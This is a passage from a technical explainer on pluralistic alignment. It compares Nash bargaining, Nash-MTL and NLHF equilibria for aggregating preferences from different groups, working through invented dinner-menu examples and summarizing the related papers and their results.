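The last axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that removing options the parties wouldn't have agreed on leaves the agreement unchanged. Suppose a shortage of lentils limits curry to half the suggestions. The even split is still possible, so it remains the solution. This axiom rules out the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Under that solution, the shortage would raise stew to two thirds of the suggestions, because it halves the most the vegetarians could gain.

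The proof that these axioms lead to the product is short. We rescale both parties' utilities so that the fallbacks are 0 and the outcome with the largest product gives each party 1. No attainable outcome can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, then by convexity the parties could also reach outcomes part of the way towards it, and a small move in that direction would increase the product. In a larger problem where every division of 2 is available, the solution gives each party 1, by symmetry and efficiency. The real problem is this larger one with some options removed, so by the last axiom it has the same solution. Undoing the rescaling puts the answer back in the original units.

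### Learning each party's rewards from labelled comparisons

The axioms assume the utilities are known. In practice, a team has to estimate them from a limited number of comparisons, and errors in one party's estimated utility affect the policy that everyone receives. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) shows how to make these estimates with a guarantee. The paper is mainly theoretical, and its Nash-welfare part covers only deterministic policies and equally weighted parties.

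The data consist of comparisons that each carry a party's label. Several annotators can supply one party's comparisons, but the party's preferences must persist from prompt to prompt. Within each party, choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with a reward of the form

$$R_m(x,y)=\theta_m\cdot\phi(x,y)+C_0$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and φ(x, y) is a list of d numerical features of the pair, which could come from the last layers of a pretrained language model. The vector θ_m records how much party m values each feature, and C₀ is a constant that keeps all rewards positive.

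Zhong and colleagues assume that the parties' tastes differ along only r directions, where r is much smaller than d. For dinners, these might be meatiness, spiciness and effort. A single maximum-likelihood fit to everybody's comparisons estimates both the shared directions and each party's position along them. Every party's comparisons therefore help to estimate the directions, while each party keeps its own reward function.

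Next, the algorithm builds a confidence set for each party, containing all the reward parameters that fit that party's comparisons reasonably well. The set is wide in directions that the comparisons seldom tested. The algorithm then scores each candidate policy by the lowest Nash welfare (the geometric mean of the parties' utilities) that any combination of parameters from these sets produces, and picks the policy with the highest score.

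This caution can change the choice. Suppose a familiar dish has an estimated utility of 0.6 to both vegetarians and meat-eaters, accurate to within 0.05. A new dish has an estimated utility of 0.7 to both groups. The meat-eaters' estimate is also accurate to within 0.05, but the vegetarians have compared few dishes like it, so its true utility to them could be as low as 0.3. The worst-case Nash welfare is 0.55 for the familiar dish and about 0.44 for the new one, so the algorithm picks the familiar dish.

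The main theorem gives a bound, which holds with high probability, on how far the chosen policy's true Nash welfare can fall short of the best deterministic policy's. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per party, so halving it requires four times as many comparisons from each party. It also grows with a coverage factor, which is large if the comparisons give little information about the responses that the best policy would give. This factor is the maximum over the parties, so poor coverage for one party can weaken the whole guarantee.

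Learning jointly helps most when there are many parties. With 4,096 features, three directions of taste and 1,000 parties, the bound on each party's squared estimation error is roughly a thirteenth of the bound for a party learning alone, ignoring constants that the theorem doesn't specify. Joint learning offers no such advantage with two parties.

In a simulation, Zhong and colleagues divided 24 parties into three clusters with different tastes. Each method chose among all 729 deterministic policies that assign one of nine responses to each of three prompts. Their method came closer to the best Nash welfare than learning each party's rewards separately. Fitting one reward model to everybody's comparisons fell substantially short of the best Nash welfare, even with 3,000 or more comparisons per party. This gap remained when every party had equal total weight in the pooled data, so it came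 from discarding the party labels. Discarding them can hide a compromise that all parties would accept.

A deterministic policy always gives the same response to a given prompt, so with only one dinner prompt it can't split evenly between stew and curry. With many prompts, it can achieve a split by suggesting stew for some and curry for others, because the utilities are averages over prompts. For preferences that no reward can represent, the paper computes a von Neumann winner instead.

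The guarantee assumes that parties answer honestly. Zhong and colleagues cite later work by Kleine Buening and colleagues showing that rules of this kind, including Zhong and colleagues' own, aren't strategyproof. A party can sometimes get a better policy by misreporting its preferences.

### Choosing a fallback

Preference comparisons don't show what happens to a party if there is no agreement. To set that baseline, a team might use what the party could get elsewhere, the result of keeping the current model, or zero on the utility scale.

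Using the current model as the disagreement point guarantees that the new one makes nobody worse off, but it also preserves existing imbalances. Suppose the current model suggests stew 50% of the time, curry 20% and toast, which neither group wants, 30%. With equal weights, the two groups split the 30% evenly, so the new model suggests stew 65% of the time and curry 35%. If the current model already suggests only stew and curry, at 70% and 30%, no agreement can make both groups better off.

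Parties have a reason to influence the choice of disagreement point, because a better fallback gets them more. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) notes that players often treat their disagreement point strategically. A group might claim an alternative it doesn't have, so the team should check such claims.

### Why a harmless-looking constant matters

A team can also choose a fallback without noticing, through the constant C₀ in the reward formula. Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so C₀ cancels and no number of comparisons can determine it. It doesn't cancel in a product of utilities, and Zhong and colleagues remark that different values of C₀ can lead to different policies.

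The dinner case shows how large the effect can be if the policy can randomize and the groups have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Let each group's preferred dish be worth 1 + C and the other dish C. The objective becomes

$$0.6\log(p+C)+0.4\log(1-p+C)$$

The derivative is zero when 0.6(1 − p + C) = 0.4(p + C), which gives p = 0.6 + 0.2C.

| Constant C | Equivalent fallback for each group | Probability of stew |
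|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% |
| 1 | −1 | 80% |
| 2 | −2 | 100% |

Adding C to a utility is the same as subtracting a fallback of −C. At C = 1, the calculation treats failing to agree as worth −1, when always getting the wrong dish is worth 0 and always getting the right one is worth 1. This raises the total to be shared from 1 to 3, and the meat-eaters receive 60% of it, or 1.8. Subtracting the 1 that was added to their utility leaves them with 0.8. Above C = 2, the formula would give them more than 100% of the suggestions, so the policy always suggests stew.

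When the constant C is much larger than the utilities, log(u + C) is nearly linear in u, so maximizing Nash welfare, the sum of these logarithms, is nearly the same as maximizing the weighted average utility. The resulting policy can therefore serve only the larger group, even if it is described as optimizing Nash welfare.

With equal weights, the constant makes no difference in this example because the two groups' utilities mirror each other. It matters when one group's rewards are more spread out than the other's. In a Bradley–Terry model, the spread reflects how consistently people choose. If meat-eaters pick stew in 73% of their comparisons and vegetarians pick curry in 62% of theirs, the reward differences are about 1 and 0.5. If the less-preferred dish is worth C to each group, the best policy suggests stew with probability 0.5 + 0.5C. At C = 0 the split is even, as invariance to rescaling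 requires. At C = 1 the policy always suggests stew, only because the vegetarian annotators chose less consistently.

The proof requires C₀ to exceed the largest absolute value that the reward can have, before adding the constant, under the assumed limits on θ and φ. Setting loose limits to be safe therefore requires a larger constant. If the real rewards were +0.5 and −0.5 but the limits allowed 2.5, C₀ would have to be above 2.5, so even the less-preferred dish would be worth more than 2. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a policy free to randomize would then always suggest stew.

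An appendix to the paper fixes this by subtracting a separate zero point from each party's utilities. Adding a constant to all of a party's utilities then shifts its zero point by the same amount, so the constant cancels. The team still has to choose each zero point, but it does so explicitly, based on what the party would otherwise receive.

### Where to put the logarithm

The logarithm in this objective applies to each party's average utility over many responses. Standard reinforcement learning can more directly use a reward that applies the logarithm to each response, the weighted sum of log(R_m + C). But the expected reward is then a plain average over responses, so the best policy always gives whichever response scores highest. In the 60–40 dinner case, that response is stew for any positive C.

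The correct gradient is a weighted sum of the parties' own gradients:

$$\sum_m \frac{w_m}{u_m-d_m}\,\nabla u_m$$

A party that has gained little counts for more. If the policy suggests stew 90% of the time and the groups have equal weights and zero fallbacks, the vegetarians' gradient counts nine times as much as the meat-eaters'. A team can set these gradient weights from a running estimate of each party's average utility, but the estimates become unreliable when a party's gain is close to zero.

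### Bargaining over each update

Nash-MTL, which Navon and colleagues proposed, also combines gradients, but its parties bargain over the direction of each parameter update. It comes from multi-task learning, in which one model learns several tasks at once. The parties are the tasks, or more generally the training objectives, and the disagreement point is to leave the parameters unchanged.

Let g_m be the direction that improves objective m fastest, with a length that shows how fast. For a small step Δ, the objective's gain is approximately the inner product g_m · Δ. Nash-MTL looks for the step of limited length that maximizes

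$$\sum_m \log(g_m\cdot\Delta)$$

At the best step, the derivative of this sum, Σ g_m/(g_m · Δ), must point in the same direction as Δ. Otherwise, turning the step slightly without lengthening it would increase the sum. Apart from its length, the step is therefore a weighted sum of the gradients, Σ α_m g_m, in which each weight is one divided by that objective's gain. Writing G for the matrix of inner products between gradients, the weights solve

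$$\alpha_m\,(G\alpha)_m=1\quad\text{for every objective } m$$

For two objectives, Nash-MTL scales both gradients to the same length and adds them. If one gradient is ten times as long as the other, a plain sum mostly follows the longer one, whereas Nash-MTL gives both equal influence. Navon and colleagues regard invariance to rescaling as the only axiom that isn't a natural requirement for tasks, but they adopt it to keep objectives with longer gradients from dominating.

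With more objectives, the weights also depend on how the gradients overlap. Suppose two of three objectives have nearly identical gradients and the third is perpendicular to them, all of the same length. Adding them with equal weights moves the model twice as far in the shared direction as in the third. Nash-MTL gives each of the similar objectives a smaller weight, because a step along one's gradient also improves the other, and the model moves only about 1.4 times as far in the shared direction. Splitting one objective into two near-copies therefore still increases its influence, but by less than it would with equal weights.

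Navon and colleagues prove that training approaches a Pareto stationary point, where some weighted average of the gradients is zero and no small step improves every objective. This does not guarantee that the final policy is the bargaining solution. In the dinner case, more stew always means less curry, so the two groups' gradients point in opposite directions. If the model begins at 70% stew and 30% curry, Nash-MTL leaves it there. The disagreement point moves with the model after each update, so where training ends depends on where it began.

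The 2022 experiments with Nash-MTL did not involve language models. On ten simulated robot tasks, a single policy trained with Nash-MTL succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 90% for ten separately trained policies and 49% for a shared policy trained without a special method for combining gradients. Calculating a gradient for every task made training more than five times slower, but updating the task weights only once every 100 steps removed nearly all the extra time and still gave an 87% success rate. When the tasks were to predict 11 properties of molecules, Nash-MTL beat the other ways of sharing a model but was still 62% worse on average than separate models.

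Two later papers apply the idea to other parts of training, and neither has people as the parties. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* uses bargaining to train a model on a main task alongside auxiliary tasks that serve only to help with the main one. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* treats a model's specialized sub-networks as the parties.

### Nash-MTL on language models

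In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) tested whether Nash-MTL and eight other established methods could train a language model on several objectives without sacrificing any of them. Their main task was a set of mathematics problems, with separate rewards for a correct answer, a short response and a clear layout. They counted an objective as suffering interference if its reward fell well below its peak while another objective's reward improved.

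They ran these experiments with two training algorithms, including group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each sampled answer against others to the same prompt and limits how much one update can exploit a high score. Under GRPO, Nash-MTL and nearly every other method failed to protect accuracy on both of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models they tested. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only one of the ten methods, which included one of their own, showed interference. The choice of model therefore mattered more than whether the method used bargaining.

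Results were similar with the other algorithm, a version of REINFORCE without GRPO's limit on updates. On the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, accuracy under Nash-MTL and seven of the other established methods peaked at 53–58% and ended at 38–46%, below the starting 48%. Responses also became much shorter. The brevity reward went to any response shorter than the running average of all earlier ones, so training always favored still shorter responses, which probably left out some of the working that leads to a correct answer.

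There may have been little conflict for bargaining over single updates to resolve. Lu and Jiang measured the angles between the objectives' gradients and found that the gradients seldom pointed in opposing directions, even though accuracy fell during training. Nash-MTL's guarantee that every objective improves also applies only to small steps along exact gradients, whereas a language model's gradients are noisy estimates from sampled responses. Scaling these gradients to similar lengths could amplify the noise, because an objective that has almost stopped improving has a short gradient that is mostly noise.

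A separate test on following instructions provides a rough check on whether these updates produce a good bargain. It rewarded obeying the stated constraints, writing up to 150 words (a stand-in for helpfulness) and being brief. Nash-MTL averaged 0.67, 0.63 and 0.96 on the three. With zero as the fallback, its Nash product was 0.41, compared with 0.45 for adding up the rewards with fixed equal weights and 0.52 for MGDA, another method for combining gradients. The ranking is uncertain because Nash-MTL's length score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.31.

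## One population worked through both methods

If the menu has only stew and curry, a model can at best alternate between them when two groups disagree. Adding a third dish that both groups like allows a real compromise, and the two methods treat that compromise very differently.

A is the stew, B is a vegetable lasagne and C is the curry. Out of every 100 people, 60 are meat-eaters who rank A over B over C, with utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0. The other 40 are vegetarians who rank C over B over A, with utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0. Both groups get 0 if they fail to agree. For now, everyone always votes for the dish with the higher utility.

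A utility of 0.7 for lasagne means that a meat-eater would be as happy with lasagne every evening as with stew on 70% of evenings and curry on the rest. This population and most of its variations are invented, and their results are calculated directly, not taken from a published study.

### A compromise that loses the vote

Each entry in this table is the share of people who prefer the dish in that row to the dish in that column:

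| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 50% |

A wins both its contests because the same 60 people rank it first. Against a model that always suggests A, a policy that suggests A with probability a gets 0.4 + 0.1a of the votes, which reaches one half only when a = 1. So without a penalty, the only equilibrium is to always suggest A. The meat-eaters get a utility of 1 and the vegetarians get 0.

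A reward model wouldn't choose the lasagne either. Halpern and colleagues explain that a sufficiently flexible Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative. If the data compare every pair equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 40%, so A gets the highest score.

For bargaining, let the policy suggest the three dishes with probabilities a, b and c. The utilities are

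$$u_{\text{meat}} = a + 0.7b, \qquad u_{\text{veg}} = c + 0.7b$$

| Policy | Meat-eaters | Vegetarians | Product | Votes against "always A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Always B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 40% |
| Always C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| Half A, half C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 45% |

With equal weights, the bargaining solution is always B. If a small share of the suggestions moves from B to A, the meat-eaters gain 0.3 for each unit moved and the vegetarians lose 0.7. Both groups start from 0.7, so the vegetarians lose more in percentage terms than the meat-eaters gain. A move toward C has the same effect with the groups reversed.

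If the meat-eaters have weight w, moving toward A raises the weighted Nash product only when 0.3w is greater than 0.7(1 − w), that is, when w exceeds 0.7. Weighting the groups by size, at 0.6 and 0.4, therefore still gives B every time. Above 0.7, the solution gives A a probability of (10w − 7)/3. At a weight of 0.8, this means A a third of the time and B the rest.

The equilibrium changes much more abruptly with group size. If the meat-eaters fell from 51% of the population to 49%, it would switch from always A to always C. B is an equilibrium only at exactly 50%, where every other policy is also an equilibrium.

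Averaged over all 100 people, B gives a utility of 0.7 and A gives 0.6, so a team could prefer B without any special concern for minorities. B loses the vote because a vote counts a meat-eater's slight preference for stew over lasagne as much as a vegetarian's strong preference for lasagne over stew.

### Same rankings, different strengths

If B's utility falls to 0.4 for both groups, nobody's ranking changes, so the table of votes and the equilibrium stay the same. But alternating between A and C gives each group 0.5, more than the 0.4 they get from B, so the bargaining solution no longer includes B.

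| B's utility to both groups | Equilibrium | Highest average utility | Bargaining, equal weights | Bargaining, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Always A | Always B | Always B | Always B |
| 0.4 | Always A | Always A | Half A, half C | 60% A, 40% C |

Maximizing average utility agrees with bargaining when B is worth 0.7 and with the equilibrium when B is worth 0.4. At 0.4, neither the votes nor the average protects the vegetarians, so a team that wants them to get something has to choose an objective that does.

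The change also depends on the policy being able to randomize. A policy that must always give the same answer to this prompt would still choose B at 0.4, because A and C each leave one group with nothing, which makes the product zero.

### When both methods give the same answer

The methods can also agree, as they do for a different population of three equal-sized groups with different favorite dishes. The A-first group ranks A over B over C, the B-first group ranks B over C over A, and the C-first group ranks C over A over B. Everyone gives their middle choice a utility of 0.5.

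The majority preferences form a cycle, as they did with the risotto, so the equilibrium is to suggest each dish a third of the time. Equal-weight bargaining gives the same mix, and every group gets 0.5.

Suppose the A-first group likes B more than before and gives it 0.9. Its ranking is the same, so the equilibrium doesn't move. At the bargaining solution, a slightly higher probability for any dish must improve the objective by the same amount, which gives three equations for the groups' utilities:

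$$\frac{1}{u_A}+\frac{0.5}{u_C} \;=\; \frac{0.9}{u_A}+\frac{1}{u_B} \;=\; \frac{0.5}{u_B}+\frac{1}{u_C} \;=\; 3$$

The utilities are about 0.54 for the A-first group, 0.74 for the B-first group and 0.43 for the C-first group. They come from a policy that suggests A about 6% of the time, B 54% and C 40%. B's share rises because it now pleases two groups.

Under Nash bargaining, the A-first group gets less utility because it is easier to please. It would have got 0.63 if the policy had stayed at one third each, and it could get that policy back by claiming that B was still worth only 0.5 to it. Under the Nash equilibrium, the group could gain from a different lie. If it voted for B over A, B would beat both other dishes, the equilibrium policy would always suggest B, and the group would get 0.9.

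Changing the group sizes also makes the two methods give different results. Suppose every middle utility is 0.5 again, but the A-first group is now 40% of the population and the other two groups are 30% each.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Bargaining, weighted by size | 43% | 33% | 23% |

In a three-way cycle, the equilibrium gives each dish a probability proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Adding A-first voters shrinks C's lead over A, so B's probability falls. The C-first group then gets a utility of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the larger A-first group and 0.4 for the B-first group, which is the same size as the C-first group. Bargaining gives the A-first group 0.6 and the other two 0.45 each, in proportion to their weights. The two methods' original agreement depended on the groups matching in both size and strength of preference.

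### One table of votes, several bargains

The lasagne example shows that rankings don't determine the bargaining solution. Pooled votes contain even less information because they don't show which rankings people hold.

Zhong and colleagues give an example in which half the population ranks A over B over C, with rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half has the reverse ranking and rewards. Every pooled comparison comes out 50–50, so a reward model gives no basis for singling out B, and every policy is an equilibrium. With party labels, their method picks B, which gives each half a reward of 1/2.

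Their method considers only policies that always give the same response. If the policy can randomize, giving A half the time and C half the time also gives each half of the population an expected utility of 1/2, so it ties with B. Raising B's utility to 0.7 for both groups makes B the only solution.

A small extension of their example shows that the pooled votes don't even indicate which dish is the compromise. Keep the middle utility at 0.7 and rearrange the rankings:

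| First half | Second half | Every pooled vote | Bargaining solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B over C | C over B over A | 50–50 | Always B |
| B over A over C | C over A over B | 50–50 | Always A |
| A over C over B | B over C over A | 50–50 | Always C |

A method that receives only the pooled votes must treat all three populations alike. Its safest choice is to suggest each dish a third of the time, which gives everyone about 0.57 instead of 0.7. It can't guarantee both halves more than that, because at least one dish must be suggested a third of the time or less, and that dish might be the compromise.

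This problem doesn't depend on tied votes. Take a population in which 20% rank A over B over C, 40% rank B over A over C, and 40% rank C over A over B. A beats both B and C, and B beats C, all by 60–40, exactly as with the meat-eaters and vegetarians. If everyone's middle choice has a utility of 0.7, always suggesting A gives 20% of people a utility of 1 and everyone else 0.7. Bargaining also picks A, whether the three groups are weighted equally or by size.

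A developer who has only the 60–40 table therefore can't tell whether the equilibrium suits everyone reasonably well or leaves 40% of the population with nothing.

### What a team would have to ask

NLHF needs much less data than bargaining, because pooled votes are enough. Nobody has to record who answered, how strongly they felt or what they would get without an agreement.

The voters must still represent the population. In the lasagne example, if each vegetarian answered more than one and a half times as many questions as each meat-eater, vegetarians would supply most of the votes and the equilibrium would switch to always C. Zhong and colleagues simulated a similar imbalance, with one party supplying twice as many comparisons as the other. Counting every comparison equally left an error that more data didn't remove, while averaging the two parties' vote tables brought the error toward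 zero. Party labels can therefore help NLHF too, by making it possible to correct the weights.

Before bargaining, a team should check whether people actually disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that an anonymous 50–50 vote can have at least three explanations. Everyone might be choosing inconsistently, the population might be split into two firm camps, or nobody might have a preference but the form forces them to pick.

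Asking the same person the same question twice helps separate these cases. With a 60–40 vote, two randomly chosen people disagree 48% of the time. If everyone has a firm view, a person asked twice never contradicts herself, but if everyone independently picks stew with 60% probability each time, she contradicts herself 48% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the rate of disagreement and the rate of self-contradiction measures the lasting disagreement, and that a "no preference" option reveals how many people are undecided. In their simulations, anonymous votes alone did little better than chance at choosing the right response to a disagreement. Only repeated questions and a "no preference" option together identified all the cases reliably. The simulated people followed the paper's own model, so these results check the theory but aren't evidence about real annotators.

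Even with both additions, the team can't tell the three 50–50 dinner populations apart, because everyone in them has a firm preference about every pair. To distinguish them, the team has to link each person's answers to different questions. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C if B is the compromise, but prefers C to B if A is the compromise.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) works out how few questions per person are enough under stronger assumptions. Like Zhong and colleagues, it treats a utility as a weighted sum of a response's features, but it gives each voter separate weights. One comparison per voter is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, but it can't show how widely utilities vary around that average, so it can't support an objective that accounts for inequality.

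Two comparisons per voter are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights, and one is enough if voters answer only when their preference is strong. A team could then estimate the Nash welfare of any response, as long as every voter's utility for it is positive. These results assume that the team can construct a pair of responses that differ in any chosen combination of features, and they put every voter's weights on a common scale.

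Without such structure, anonymous votes aren't enough to determine even the average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes that standard RLHF and DPO can't find the policy with the highest average reward when people's rewards differ. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem can arise even with one prompt and two responses.

Even with party labels, the votes don't show how strong each preference is. If all meat-eaters always choose stew over lasagne, their votes are the same whether lasagne is worth 0.7 or 0.4 to them. A team could ask them to choose between a guaranteed lasagne and a lottery between stew and curry at various odds, or ask whether each preference is strong or weak.

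Inconsistent choices can also reveal how strong preferences are if they follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose each person's rewards are twice their utilities. If meat-eaters' utility for lasagne is 0.7, they choose stew over lasagne about 65% of the time and lasagne over curry about 80% of the time. If it is 0.4, the figures are about 77% and 69%. The log-odds show how far lasagne lies between the other two dishes. Bargaining doesn't need a common unit for the two groups, but the votes still don't reveal the fallback it needs.

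The same inconsistency can change the equilibrium. With lasagne at 0.7 and rewards still twice the utilities, lasagne beats stew by about 53% to 47% in the pooled vote, even though 60% of people like stew better. Lasagne also beats curry, so the equilibrium is to always suggest lasagne. Stew wins only if people choose consistently enough for meat-eaters to pick it over lasagne more than about 81% of the time.

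The lasagne result depends on the assumption that people always vote for the dish they like better. Noisy votes carry some information about how strong people's preferences are, but NLHF doesn't become bargaining by using them. Zhong and colleagues show that with two equally weighted parties and Bradley–Terry choices, the option with the highest total reward wins the pooled vote. If lasagne is worth 0.4 and the groups are equally large, stew and curry tie, and always suggesting stew is one of the equilibria. Equal-weight bargaining would suggest stew half the time and curry half the time.

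Few existing datasets contain everything bargaining needs. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares the judgments of different groups of annotators, reports that few datasets have several people judge the same item and keep each person's label. HelpSteer2 provides combined scores without annotator identities. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same item. This lack of overlap is less of an obstacle for bargaining, which can learn a party's utility from items the other parties never saw.

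MultiPref comes closer. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 comparisons on a five-point scale, so the dataset records both the type of annotator and a rough strength of preference. But a team would still have to decide whether crowdworkers and experts are the parties whose interests it wants to balance, and set their fallbacks.

### Votes with no utilities behind them

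Bargaining can fail even when a team knows exactly how every party votes. The three types of people that Munos and colleagues use to argue for NLHF are such a case. Each type has one firm preference among three responses and splits evenly on the other two pairs:

| Type | Share of population | Always prefers | Splits evenly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 − ε | y₂ to y₁ | y₁ and y₃, y₂ and y₃ |
| 2 | 1/3 + ε/2 | y₁ to y₃ | y₁ and y₂, y₂ and y₃ |
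| 3 | 1/3 + ε/2 | y₃ to y₂ | y₁ and y₂, y₁ and y₃ |

ε controls how far the population is from an equal three-way split. For any ε between −1/3 and 1/3, an equilibrium policy gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 1/3 + ε/2 each and y₃ a probability of 1/3 − ε. If Type 1 makes up 30% of the population and the other types 35% each, the policy produces y₁ 35% of the time, y₂ 35% and y₃ 30%.

These probabilities don't match the share of people who favor each response. Type 1's favorite, y₂, gets 35% although Type 1 is 30% of the population, while Type 3's favorite, y₃, gets 30% although Type 3 is 35%.

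Bargaining among the three types requires a utility for each response. Type 1 splits evenly between y₁ and y₃ and between y₃ and y₂, so if an even split means equal utility, all three responses must have the same utility. But Type 1 always prefers y₂ to y₁. The other types have the same problem. No utilities fit these preferences, so there is no product of gains to maximize. The equilibrium can still be computed, because it requires only the votes.

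The even splits could instead come from people who have consistent rankings but disagree with others of their type. If half of Type 1 ranked y₃ over y₂ over y₁ and the other half ranked y₂ over y₁ over y₃, Type 1 as a whole would vote exactly as in the table. If the other types divided in the same way, a team could bargain among six parties instead of three, once it had measured their utilities and set their fallbacks. Asking people the same question twice would help show which explanation is right, because people with firm rankings would repeat their answers, while those who choose at random would contradict themselves half the time.

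## Choosing between them: what each promises majorities and minorities

In the lasagne example, the equilibrium leaves 40 people in 100 with nothing, while bargaining gives everyone a dish they like. But the equilibrium has its own guarantees and needs only votes, whereas bargaining needs information that most teams don't have.

### The case for the equilibrium

If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, giving any other response overrules a majority. The equilibrium never does this, but reward-based training can. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank colors. Three rank blue over red over green, and two rank red over green over blue. Blue beats each of the other colors by three votes to two. But red wins 7 of its 10 pairwise votes, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so a reward model ranks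 red first.

They tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, using 2,048 synthetic comparisons from such a population. The RLHF policy answered red almost every time, and a policy trained with SPO, the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues, answered blue. When green was no longer an option, the RLHF policy switched to blue, although nobody's preference between blue and red had changed. The SPO policy kept answering blue. In a population whose votes formed a cycle, SPO gave each color about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one arbitrary color.

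These results match the theory, but they come from one prompt with three one-word answers. Whether red is a mistake is also debatable. If everyone values their second choice at 0.7, always answering red gives an average utility of 0.82, compared with 0.6 for blue. Bargaining between the two groups would also choose red, whether the groups are weighted equally or by size. Blue is the right answer only for a team that thinks majorities should win even when their preference is slight.

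Exact clones, meaning copies of a response that people rank identically against everything else, also don't affect how the equilibrium divides probability among distinct responses. This is useful because a language model can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose the three-dish circle of stew, curry and risotto gains a second stew recipe that people find interchangeable with the first. A reward model trained on every pair equally often now ranks risotto first, because it beats both stews. The equilibrium still gives a third to curry, a third to risotto and a third to the two stews combined.

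Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can still change the equilibrium, however close they are to the original. If 50.1% of people prefer a slight rewording of a winning response, all the probability moves to the new wording. Bargaining handles both exact copies and near-copies at least as well. An exact copy doesn't give any party a utility it couldn't already get, and a near-copy changes the parties' utilities only slightly. The handling of clones is therefore a reason to prefer the equilibrium to RLHF, but not to bargaining.

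The strongest theoretical argument for the equilibrium is a theorem by Brandl and colleagues about two requirements:

- Population-consistency: if two separate groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group must be able to choose it too.
- Composition-consistency: adding variants of one option must not change the probabilities of the others, and the variants must divide their share as they would in a vote among themselves.

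Given some background conditions, such as continuity, maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets both requirements. No deterministic rule can meet both.

The obvious rival is random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and follows that voter's first choice. It gives a 40% minority its favorite 40% of the time. It is population-consistent and ignores clones, but it isn't composition-consistent. Brandl and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem that replaces composition-consistency with two requirements, ignoring clones and always choosing a Condorcet winner. Random dictatorship fails only the Condorcet requirement. Someone who doubts that a 51% majority should get every response therefore won't be persuaded by this version, because it assumes that the majority should.

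### Average utility from votes alone

Another argument for the equilibrium doesn't assume that majorities should win. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility a training method can lose because it sees only comparisons. They call the worst case the method's distortion:

$$\text{distortion}=\sup_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\text{highest achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}$$

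A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the policy with the best average outcome for people, while a distortion of 5 means that its policy might deliver only a fifth of that average.

Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with κ times their utilities as the scores. The higher κ is, the more consistently people choose the response they like better. At κ = 10, someone who gets 0.1 more utility from one response than from another chooses it about 73% of the time.

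| Method | Distortion without a KL constraint | Distortion with a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | At most about κ/2 | At most about κ/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about κ | Exponential in κ or unbounded, depending on which pairs people compare |

These bounds omit terms that matter less as κ grows. With a KL constraint, they compare against the best policy that stays equally close to the reference model. Halpern and colleagues add that no method can guarantee less than about κ/2 if each person supplies a single comparison, so NLHF is as good as possible in this sense.

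A two-response example shows where κ/2 comes from. Out of 1,000 people, 953 get a utility of 0.01 from y and nothing from y', while the other 47 get 1 from y' and nothing from y. At κ = 10, the 953 are nearly indifferent and choose y about 52.5% of the time, while the 47 almost never choose it. Response y wins the pooled vote with 50.03%, so the equilibrium always gives y. The average utility is then 0.0095. Always giving y' would raise it to 0.047, or 4.9 times as much, close to the limit of about 5 for κ = 10.

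This guarantee covers average utility, not the Nash product. With only stew and curry on the menu, always suggesting stew gives a 60–40 population the highest average but makes the Nash product zero. The guarantee is also only relative to other methods that rely on votes. A team that had measured people's utilities could maximize the average directly.

### When the equilibrium preserves minority preferences

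Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, make the stronger claim that NLHF can preserve minority preferences even without a KL penalty. They prove that, if no vote is tied, the equilibrium mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner, and they argue that a Condorcet winner is unlikely when a model has many possible responses.

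The first result also shows when minorities lose out. If 51% of people prefer one response to every other, it gets all the probability and the remaining 49% may get nothing. This holds even when the votes among the other responses form a cycle. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote, so the fourth gets all the probability.

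For the second result, Liu and colleagues assume that each annotator builds a ranking by drawing responses one at a time, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. As the number of responses n grows and the number of annotators stays fixed, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks like 1/√n for three annotators and almost like 1/n for a large odd number of annotators, ignoring logarithmic factors. It shrinks even if one response has a much larger weight than the rest.

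This depends on the number of annotators staying fixed. Under the same assumptions, a randomly drawn person prefers response i to response j with probability

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}$$

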